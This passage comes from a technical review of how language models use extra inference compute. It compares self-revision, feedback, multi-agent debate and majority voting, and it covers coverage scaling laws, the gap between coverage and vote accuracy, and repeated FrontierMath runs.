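Reasoning models also revise within a single answer, often after writing "Wait" or "Alternatively". Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, tested whether this makes longer answers better. They studied the open models QwQ, DeepSeek-R1, LIMO, and smaller models trained on R1's outputs. For each question, they sampled five answers and ranked them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. On questions where a model gave both right and wrong answers, the right ones were shorter on average. Longer answers also contained more uses of "wait".

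That pattern doesn't prove that revising causes mistakes, because a model may write more when it can't find an answer. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested the effect of revision more directly on 90 AIME problems. They removed the model's final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively" and made it continue, repeating this for 40 rounds. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and for the smallest R1 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It rose at first for LIMO and for the R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, then fluctuated.

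The measured rescue rate was below 10% in all of these models. The larger R1 models usually kept a wrong answer when they revised it, 72% of the time for the 32-billion-parameter model and 70% for the 14-billion one. QwQ kept its wrong answers only 32% of the time, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a better result from a similar intervention. Accuracy continued to rise to some extent when a model was blocked from ending its reasoning two, four or six times, with "Wait" added each time. Six extensions are far fewer than 40, so this fits the early gains that Zeng and colleagues saw in their stronger models. A little more thinking can help a model that stops too soon, but further extensions eventually stop helping.

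### Telling the model that it is wrong, or what is wrong

An oracle's verdict shows whether an answer is wrong, but not where the mistake is. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this minimal feedback with an explanation of the mistake. A model answered a question, received feedback if it was wrong, and tried again for up to ten rounds. In one condition, the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" In another, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake after seeing the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

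Explanations helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 with explanations and about 47% with the bare verdict, a difference of eight problems out of thirty. On GPQA, it scored 96.5% with explanations and about 86% without. Both conditions used oracle stopping, so the model could not reach either score alone.

The GPQA score with the bare verdict is less impressive than it looks, since guessing without repeats would reach 100% on four-option questions by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues observed that on multiple-choice tests, models often kept choosing the same one or two options even after feedback had ruled them out. The researchers got better results by generating 25 new answers and discarding those the oracle had already rejected, a simple form of the guessing strategy from the previous section.

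Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would have reached if it had used all the valid feedback. Even with explanations, the best models finished 15–25% below that estimate on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. With and without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to apply sound feedback in 63–100% of its remaining errors, depending on the test. Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors, and human annotators agreed with it 96% of the time. Confidence in the first answer did not predict which errors would persist.

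*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with and without guidance on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist, with about ten items on average, and a response counts as correct only if it meets every item. The guidance identified the items that the model's last response had failed. Without it, the model had to decide what to change and when to stop. The table gives scores for six of the 34 models.

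| Model | First response | Fifth response, no guidance | Fifth response, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The largest unguided gain in the main results was 2.6 points. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, but the very large difference between guided and unguided revision shows that most of them could make the necessary changes once they knew what was missing.

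Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by giving two models the complete checklist during unguided revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% instead of 31.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2% instead of 4.6%. In another test, models that received feedback on only half of the checklist items fixed most of what the feedback covered but struggled with the rest.

The scores with guidance are much closer to perfect than those in *Feedback Friction*, probably because the two tasks require different things. Many of the checklists come from reference answers, so an unmet item can reveal part of what the response should contain. Adding a missing legal point to an essay is easier than redoing a derivation after learning which step failed. Even when good feedback identifies the fault, the model still has to be able to fix it.

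### Debate against voting

A fair comparison for revision is a majority vote over as many samples as revision uses model calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 for multi-agent debate, a form of revision in which several copies of a model, called agents, read one another's answers before revising their own. An earlier study had compared a nine-response debate with a vote over only three samples. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, where a single answer scored 76.7%.

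| Total responses | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not applicable | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate looked slightly better than a majority vote over three responses, but voting over as many responses as debate used beat it by 2 points with six responses and by 5 points with nine.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) extended the comparison to seven tests and several forms of debate. Five agents based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% by voting on their first answers and 73.8% after the best form of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. The debates had two rounds, so they needed about 15 responses per question, while the vote needed five.

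For Qwen, the vote's entire lead in average accuracy came from an arithmetic test, where it scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote led by about 2 points on those six tests. Debate was therefore sometimes as accurate as voting, but it cost about three times as much.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose there are two possible answers, and every agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, so each agent is right with probability 3/5. In a round of debate, an agent reads five answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average, three of the five are right, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the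 probability is still 3/5.

The probability can rise or fall by chance in a particular debate, but its expected value stays the same, so the process is called a martingale. A vote over five independent answers does better because it is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens 68% of the time.

The weakness of this argument is that its mathematical model assumes agents only count answers. The usual case for debate is that a language model can recognize a sound argument even when most of its peers disagree, and the mathematical model leaves that possibility out. Debate improved when Choi and colleagues changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence. Experiments are needed to show whether language models can favor correct answers without that change.

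*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found some evidence that revision can help without an oracle. In debates among small models, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But a vote over nine samples matched a nine-response debate on both tests and beat it by 2.3 points on CommonSenseQA. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

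Other recent comparisons found similar results. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate and voting were within one point of each other at six token budgets from 6,000 to 32,000. Both did better than one long chain of thought, by as much as 9.9 points on GSM8K for Falcon3-7B. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The practical difficulty is that a system would have to know in advance which questions debate would help with.

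### Successive revisions against independent samples

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared sequential revision with parallel sampling using equal amounts of computation, mainly on mathematics. They found that a small model can match a much larger one on problems the small model already solves some of the time, if its computation is allocated well. Later work has tried to establish which method uses computation more effectively.

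*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight successive answers with a vote over the same number of independent samples. Parallel sampling did better on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter R1 model. It also did better on programming problems, where the system chose the program that passed the most tests instead of taking a vote.

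Gu and colleagues tested whether parallel sampling beats revision only because it selects from several answers, while revision returns the last one. Voting over the successive revised answers did not raise accuracy on AIME. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, parallel sampling's lead remained or grew, which means that the revised answers had lower coverage than the parallel samples.

Long inputs were not the main cause either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-sample accuracy on the programming problems at about 62%. The best explanation was that revised answers are too similar to one another. On one measure of similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, Gemini's independent programs averaged 0.877 and its successive ones averaged 0.963. On an AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B repeated almost the same faulty argument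 in two successive solutions and answered 147 both times.

Models also produce less reasoning when given an earlier answer. By the later rounds, some averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also shrank, by about 70% after its first response. Parallel sampling therefore used more tokens for the same number of answers, so part of its advantage in this experiment may come from extra computation.

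Zeng and colleagues found that independent samples raised coverage more than revision did on AIME, even at equal token counts. With R1-Distill-32B, revision had an advantage over voting up to about 10,000 tokens, roughly where voting has only two samples and can't yet improve on one. After that, revision stopped helping, while voting rose from 59.8% with two samples to 72.9% with 16. For QwQ, voting rose from 41.8% to 51.3%.

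A comparison in dollars shows how close the methods are at the smallest budgets. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, charged every method for all of its calls, including critiques. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted 60 competition mathematics problems, with these results:

| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
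| Two samples, majority vote | 47 | $0.098 |
| One critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Three samples, same model chooses | 52 | $0.176 |

At almost the same cost, revision and the vote differ by one solved problem, a difference too small to rank them. Revision didn't help the other model that Yang, Li and colleagues tested it on, Qwen3-Next-80B, which solved 31 problems before revision and 30 after.

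In the same study, Flash attempted 160 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. It completed 48.7% of them on its own, but only 34.4% when it reviewed its work after every two steps. Revision might seem better suited to tasks like these, since a system that acts in the world can't always undo its actions and start again.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about revision and voting. In tests of five open models on three reasoning benchmarks, successive refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations with equal token budgets. One possible reason for the conflict is the token limit on each chain. Splitting a fixed budget among many samples can cut them off before they finish, and Zeng and colleagues found that limits below 16,000 tokens significantly reduced accuracy on AIME. An equal-token comparison is therefore hard to interpret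 without knowing the limit on each chain. Sharma and Chopra's best method also takes a vote, giving more weight to answers from chains in which the model's predictions were less uncertain.

The two approaches can also be combined. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes sampling in parallel and then revising once. This would keep the variety of independent samples and the round of revision that most often helps.

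### Models trained to correct themselves

Most of these experiments ask a model to revise without training it to do so. Training could change the result by making rescues more likely and regressions less likely. Reinforcement learning is a natural method because a reward based on the final answer falls when the model spoils a right answer and rises when it fixes a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2024 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to refine its own answers, as Zeng and colleagues note in their review of the field. This method needs the answer key only during training, so a gain on new problems would be genuine self-correction.

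CorrectBench includes three methods that fine-tune a model for correction, with mixed results. A Qwen model specialized in mathematics and trained with SuperCorrect scored 84.3% on GSM8K, while a Llama 2 model trained with DCoT scored 41.2%. Tie and colleagues compare both with a single baseline of 56.75%, although the underlying models differ. The specialized model would probably have beaten that baseline without any training in correction, so we can't tell from these figures how much the training contributed.

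Self-correction training also has to teach a model to judge its own answers well, and that judgment may need to be very accurate. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ziru Chen and others in which revision beat choosing the best of several samples when the feedback was more than 90% accurate.

Reasoning models already do some revision before they give their first answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers in later rounds, while other models of similar size changed 42% to 90%. Self-correction therefore made little difference and scored 73.6%, the same as a plurality vote over ten first answers. On another test, debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% but used 14.6 times as many tokens as a single answer.

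These results narrow the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper, that language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet. Models can do so when the problem gives them a reliable way to check their work. On the SAT problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The evidence for unaided correction is much weaker on questions without such a check, where a second look often repeats the judgment that produced the first answer. On those questions, a reported gain needs to be compared with majority voting that uses the same compute before anyone can credit it to revision.

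## Why does voting stop improving while coverage keeps rising?

Coverage rises because each added sample is another chance to reach the right answer. A majority vote stops improving once there are enough samples to identify the model's most common answer, because the vote then keeps returning that answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return it.

### The limits for a single problem

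If a model solves a problem with probability p, coverage after n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula from the first section. For any p above zero, coverage approaches 1 as n grows.

The vote depends on the probabilities of all the answers. As the number of samples grows, the share that give a particular answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, by the law of large numbers. With enough samples, the most probable answer gets the most votes, so vote accuracy on the problem tends to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong.

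*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proved that the vote converges in this way by bounding the chance that any other answer gets as many votes as the model's most likely answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proved it again and showed that on hard problems, where the model can reach the right answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often, more sampling pushes coverage toward 1 and vote accuracy toward 0.

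For example, suppose the right answer has probability 0.2, one wrong answer has probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 covers many rare answers.

| Samples | Coverage | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 98.8% | about 5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | under 0.1% |

On average, twenty samples contain four right answers and ten copies of the most common wrong one. The vote succeeds only when the right answer happens to outnumber the wrong one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of votes. When the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, its chance of losing the vote also falls exponentially.

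### Vote accuracy can rise and then fall

As the number of samples grows, vote accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct, but it may not rise steadily to that level. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that vote accuracy can first improve and then decline as the number of calls grows. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites their result as evidence that agreement doesn't always indicate correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common claim that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples, but this ignores the problems on which a wrong answer is the most likely one.

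An invented benchmark shows how this happens. Each problem has two possible answers. The model is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the problems and 0.45 on the other 40%.

| Samples | Vote accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 92.9% |
| 11 | 74.0% | 99.9% |
| 101 | 66.3% | almost 100% |
| Limit | 60.0% | 100% |

On the easier problems, the right answer is by far the most common, so a vote over 11 samples gets 98.8% of them right. On the harder problems, a wrong answer is slightly more common than the right one, so voting accuracy falls slowly as samples are added, from 36.7% with 11 samples to about 16% with 101. Most of the gain on the easier problems therefore comes before most of the loss on the harder ones. With unlimited samples, voting does worse on this benchmark than a single answer, because it gets none of the harder problems right, while a single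 answer gets 45% of them right.

Bay and Yearick also attribute the decline that Chen and colleagues observed to a benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems. A real decline may be too small to notice if few problems have close votes. But someone who chooses the number of samples by testing on an easy benchmark could choose too many for a harder one.

### How a right answer can win with less than half the samples

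When a model's errors are spread across many wrong answers, the right answer only needs more votes than the most common mistake, as on problem B in the first section. It wins more reliably as the number of samples grows. If the model is right 30% of the time and divides its errors evenly among ten wrong answers, the right answer gets about 30 of 100 votes and each wrong answer gets about seven. The vote will almost always pick the right answer, even though most of the samples are wrong.

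Bay and Yearick tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, on MATH-500. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was its most common one on 45%. More than half of the problems that voting solved were therefore ones the model usually gets wrong in a single attempt.

Samples are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when a problem invites a particular mistake. The research organization Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult unpublished math problems. In its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the person who wrote one unsolved problem suggests that models fail because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. If most samples make the same assumption, they can reach the same wrong answer, and taking more votes won't reveal the mistake.

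The modal answer can also change with the sampling settings. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of the many written solutions that reach it. Changing the temperature can change which answer has the largest sum, even though it doesn't change which token is most likely at a given step. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that higher temperatures tended to lower single-sample accuracy but raise the accuracy at which voting leveled off. The best temperature for a large vote was often near 1.0, while smaller votes did better at lower temperatures.

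More variety doesn't always help the vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that coverage benefits from any probability on the right answer, whereas a vote over many samples improves only if the right answer becomes the most likely one. A new prompt might give the right answer a small chance on problems where it had none, but lower its probability on others enough for a wrong answer to overtake it. Coverage would then rise while voting accuracy fell, widening the selection gap.

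### Finding an answer takes fewer samples than electing it

Even when the right answer is the most likely one, majority voting may need far more samples to select it than coverage needs to include it. For example, the right answer might have probability 0.05 and its nearest rival 0.04, with all the others much rarer.

If each sample independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that all n samples are wrong is 0.95^n. A 95% chance of at least one right sample therefore requires 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 59 samples.

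For the vote, count each right sample as +1, each sample of the rival as −1 and everything else as 0. The total is the right answer's lead. Each sample adds 0.01 to the lead on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. After n samples, the expected lead is 0.01n and its standard deviation is about 0.3√n. The right answer is ahead with 95% probability when the expected lead is about 1.645 standard deviations:

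0.01n = 1.645 × 0.3√n, so n ≈ 2,400.

Majority voting needs about 40 times as many samples as coverage. After 59 samples, the right answer leads by only 0.6 votes on average, while chance typically shifts the lead by more than two votes in either direction.

If p is the probability of the right answer and q that of its nearest rival, the same calculation gives n ≈ 2.7 × (p + q)/(p − q)². The number of samples depends mostly on the gap between the two probabilities, but it also grows with their total. If the probabilities were 0.505 and 0.495, the gap would still be 0.01, but almost every sample would add to the random variation, so the vote would need about 27,000 samples, while coverage would need only five.

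*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this contrast. Let Δ be the difference between the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong answer. Voting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while best-of-n, which returns the sample that a reward model scores highest, needs a number proportional to 1/Δ. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the samples needed for voting but doubles them for best-of-n.

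Their formulas guarantee 95% success with about 60,000 votes or 600 best-of-n samples when the gap Δ is 0.01. These numbers are much higher than those in the first example because the guarantee must hold for every problem with that gap, including one where the two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495.

The best-of-n result assumes that the right answer always gets the highest score. With a perfect reward model, best-of-n succeeds whenever any sample is right, so its accuracy equals coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues say that the theory supports experiments in which best-of-n did better than voting, but those experiments used imperfect reward models. Whether a real reward model beats voting depends on how well it ranks answers.

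The theorem also considers only problems on which the right answer is modal. On the rest, no number of votes is enough.

### Why coverage over a benchmark follows a power law

On a single problem, the chance that every sample is wrong falls exponentially with the number of samples. If the model answers correctly half the time, each new sample halves that chance. Coverage over a whole benchmark usually rises much more slowly, because the problems differ in difficulty.

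If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark, only 0.1% of the problems remain unsolved after ten samples. If its chance of solving a problem, p, is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the benchmark, its single-sample accuracy is still 50%, but the unsolved share falls much more slowly. That share after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is 1/(k + 1). About 9% of the problems remain unsolved after ten samples, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand.

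After k samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those on which the model's chance of answering correctly in one sample is below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a chance below p is proportional to p^b when p is small, the unsolved share after k samples is therefore roughly proportional to k^(−b). Under this power law, each doubling of k multiplies the unsolved share by the same factor. The evenly spread benchmark has b = 1. A benchmark with a larger share of extremely hard problems has a smaller b, and its coverage rises more slowly.

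In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that this kind of spread produces a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in coverage implies that the very hard problems are distributed in this way. They tested this on attempts at 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had collected from Pythia, a family of small models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, as expected, while the average across problems followed a power law.

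Coverage doesn't follow a power law on every benchmark. If problems with tiny success rates are rare enough, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law in k, according to a theorem in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026). If the model has no chance on some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. With limited data, this ceiling is hard to distinguish from a slow power law, because both leave many problems unsolved.

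The spread of difficulty also affects how well anyone can predict coverage at large k. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b from the distribution of success rates across problems, instead of fitting a line to the coverage curve. On simulated data with a known b, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. A worse method is to put the benchmark's average accuracy into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which Bay and Yearick show always overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. On the evenly spread benchmark, this method would predict 99.9% coverage after ten samples, when the true figure is 91%.

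### Measurements with up to 10,000 samples

In 2024, Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. They then tried to select an answer with a majority vote, with a reward model, and with a vote weighted by its scores. The table gives coverage and the accuracy of the method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 samples.

| Samples per problem | Coverage | Selected answer correct | Selection gap |
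|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% | 42 points |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% | 57 points |

A hundred times as many samples raised coverage by 15.5 points but raised the accuracy of the selected answers by less than one point, or about one problem. All three selection methods levelled off at around 100 samples. Brown and colleagues explain that the vote stops improving because the later samples add rare right answers, which don't change the most common one. The extra coverage was usable on software and formal proofs, where tests or a proof checker could pick out a working solution.

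The unsolved share fell from 17.1% to 1.6%, roughly elevenfold, as the number of samples rose a hundredfold. If a power law holds over that range, b is about 0.5, and halving the unsolved share takes about four times as many samples. Brown and colleagues fitted a closely related curve, in which the logarithm of coverage is a power of the number of samples. It matched most of their results, but not those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

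Coverage at such large sample sizes may include lucky guesses, because the oracle checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems that ended in the right answer, and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. Even on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions had valid reasoning, and three of the other four were for one problem with a wrong answer key.

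Results from a much weaker model give more reason for doubt. Pythia-160M got 0.27% of the MATH problems right with one sample, and for 57% of them at least one of 10,000 samples was right. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a large part of that coverage probably comes from luck. A comparison with random guesses would show how much, as it did for the multiple-choice questions earlier.

Bay and Yearick studied the selection problem using a public set of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct samples, with 256 for each MATH-500 problem, drawn at a temperature of 0.8. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%. Majority voting raised this to 45% but improved very little after the first 64 samples. Coverage reached 88%, leaving a selection gap of 43 points.

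The vote settled quickly because the model kept giving the same answers. Bay and Yearick summarized the variety of answers to each problem with 1/Σp², where p is the share of samples that gave a particular answer and the sum runs over all the answers. If the samples are split evenly among ten answers, this number is ten. Its median over the 500 problems was about 13. They suggest it as a rough guide to how many samples a vote needs.

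That guide can fail on an individual problem. If two answers each have close to half the probability, the number is about two, but finding out which answer is more likely can take thousands of votes. Average accuracy over a benchmark can settle while the vote on a few problems is still undecided, so 64 samples may be enough to estimate vote accuracy on the benchmark but not to determine the model's most likely answer to every problem.

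Other models also give a single wrong answer more often than the right one on many problems. With nine samples per MATH-500 problem, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* found that GPT-4.1 mini did this on 28.4% of the problems and Qwen2.5-7B did it on 27.2%. These figures include problems with no right sample, so they are not selection gaps. The vote could therefore be right on at most about 72% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 73% for Qwen2.5-7B.

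### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath measures coverage on hard problems better than a multiple-choice test does, because its answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions that a model can't easily guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported 32 runs of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting and analyzed 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. Both attempted the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate exercises to early research.

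| Runs | GPT-5 coverage | ChatGPT Agent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. For GPT-5, the first doubling added 5.4 points and the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% no matter how many times it ran. As a check, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

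A hundred failed attempts don't prove that the model had no chance. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. The model would solve it about once in a thousand attempts, and would need about 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it at least once, so a hundred failures are quite likely.

Choosing among the 32 answers could have raised GPT-5's single-run score by at most 17 points, from 29% to 46%, whatever the selection method. A vote would have achieved only part of that gain, but Epoch AI reported coverage and not vote accuracy, so the selection gap is unknown.

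Running a different system solved more new problems than running GPT-5 again. Together, the runs that Epoch AI had collected from all models solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other system had, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14, probably because of its web access.

Part of the apparent ceiling came from errors in the benchmark. If an answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong in every run, so the problem looks impossible. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out that June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The old runs show that coverage flattened, but not how much of the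 flattening was due to GPT-5.

Newer models have overtaken those results. Tier 4, the hardest tier, originally had 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs and eight different problems across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The later GPT-5.4 reached 38% coverage over ten runs, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that models had solved 20 of the problems in total.

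GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, which matches 40 of its 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before. Coverage is therefore 100%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's own score because it counts every problem that any model solved in any run. Epoch AI considers the tier saturated.

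AI systems still have much room to improve on harder tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and required proofs or disproofs in the proof assistant Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, and the others scored zero.

A majority vote is also unlikely to return the right answer when only one attempt at a research problem succeeds. In Naskręcki, *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a model made 11 independent attempts at a problem whose answer is one large integer, and only one attempt was right. The problem counts as solved under coverage, but a vote could return the right answer only if the ten wrong answers were all different and the tie happened to break in favor of the right one.

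### Does the selection gap close as models improve?

The selection gap has to close as single-sample accuracy approaches 100%. If a problem's modal answer is wrong, the right answer is no more likely than that wrong one, so a single sample is wrong at least half the time. Such problems can therefore make up at most a share 2(1 − s) of the benchmark, where s is single-sample accuracy. With enough samples, the selection gap can't be larger than that share.

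The gap is at most 14 points at a single-sample accuracy of 93% and less than 5 points at 97.6%. Below 50%, the formula doesn't limit the gap, which depends on whether the model's wrong answers agree with each other.

Bay and Yearick calculated all three scores from the GSM8K samples that Brown and colleagues had published, with up to 10,000 samples per problem.

| Model | One sample | Vote | Coverage | Selection gap |
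|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | about 100% | 13 points |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | about 100% | 3 points |

The gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy is smaller for the larger model because its most common answer is more often correct. Coverage was already close to its maximum for both models, so the gap shrank entirely because majority voting became more accurate.

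The gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy can also close without any improvement in the vote. If training makes a model always give the answer to each question that it used to give most often, single-sample accuracy rises to the level where majority-vote accuracy used to settle. Coverage falls to that same level because the model no longer produces the rarer correct answers. Sampling at temperature zero also closes the gap, since every attempt gives the same answer.

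Training may raise single-sample accuracy partly by making a model's answers more consistent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites work by Costello and colleagues in which voting helped less as repeated self-training raised single-sample accuracy. This would happen if the model had learned to solve more problems, but also if it had only become more consistent. Comparing vote accuracy and coverage before and after training would help distinguish the two, because greater consistency alone raises neither.

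The gap between coverage and voting accuracy depends partly on how hard the test is for the model. With one sample, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 77% of the time on GSM8K and 27% of the time on MATH. With a larger number of samples, the same for both tests, the gap was 13 points on GSM8K and about 57 points on MATH. A stronger model will have a small gap on both tests, but people will also use it on harder problems, where its right answers may again be too rare to win a vote.

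## What can a system learn from agreement among its own samples?

Agreement among samples shows how strongly a model favors one answer, and any system that samples more than once can measure it without an answer key. It works well as a signal to stop sampling, because more votes rarely change a clear lead. It is a much weaker sign that the leading answer is right, and rules based on agreement have reduced computation without raising accuracy. Used as a reward in training, agreement can bring large early gains, but longer training can make a model consistently repeat the same wrong answers.

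Agreement usually means the share of samples that gave the most common answer. If this share were a reliable estimate of accuracy, answers with 80% agreement would be right 80% of the time. *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured the average gap between agreement and accuracy on two sets of school word problems, with 20 samples per problem. The gap was 4 to 8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but 15 to 20 points for Qwen-turbo, whose agreement tended to exceed its accuracy. Even on easy problems, the same level of agreement can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models.

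### Stopping when enough samples agree

A fixed vote over 40 samples wastes most of them when the first ten nearly all match. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks the votes after each sample and stops once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. Its standard version looks only at the leader's votes, v₁, and the runner-up's, v₂. It starts by treating every split between the two answers as equally likely, so after the votes, the leader's share of the two answers' probability follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. The part of that distribution above one half is the probability that the leader is the model's more likely answer. Sampling stops when this probability passes 0.95 or the system reaches its sample limit.

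| Votes for leader and runner-up | Probability that the leader is ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 93.8% | continue |
| 4 and 0 | 96.9% | stop |
| 5 and 1 | 93.8% | continue |
| 6 and 1 | 96.5% | stop |
| 4 and 4 | 50.0% | continue |

Four matching answers in a row are therefore enough. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets, limiting samples to 40 on the reasoning tasks and to between 50 and 1,000 on the programming tasks.

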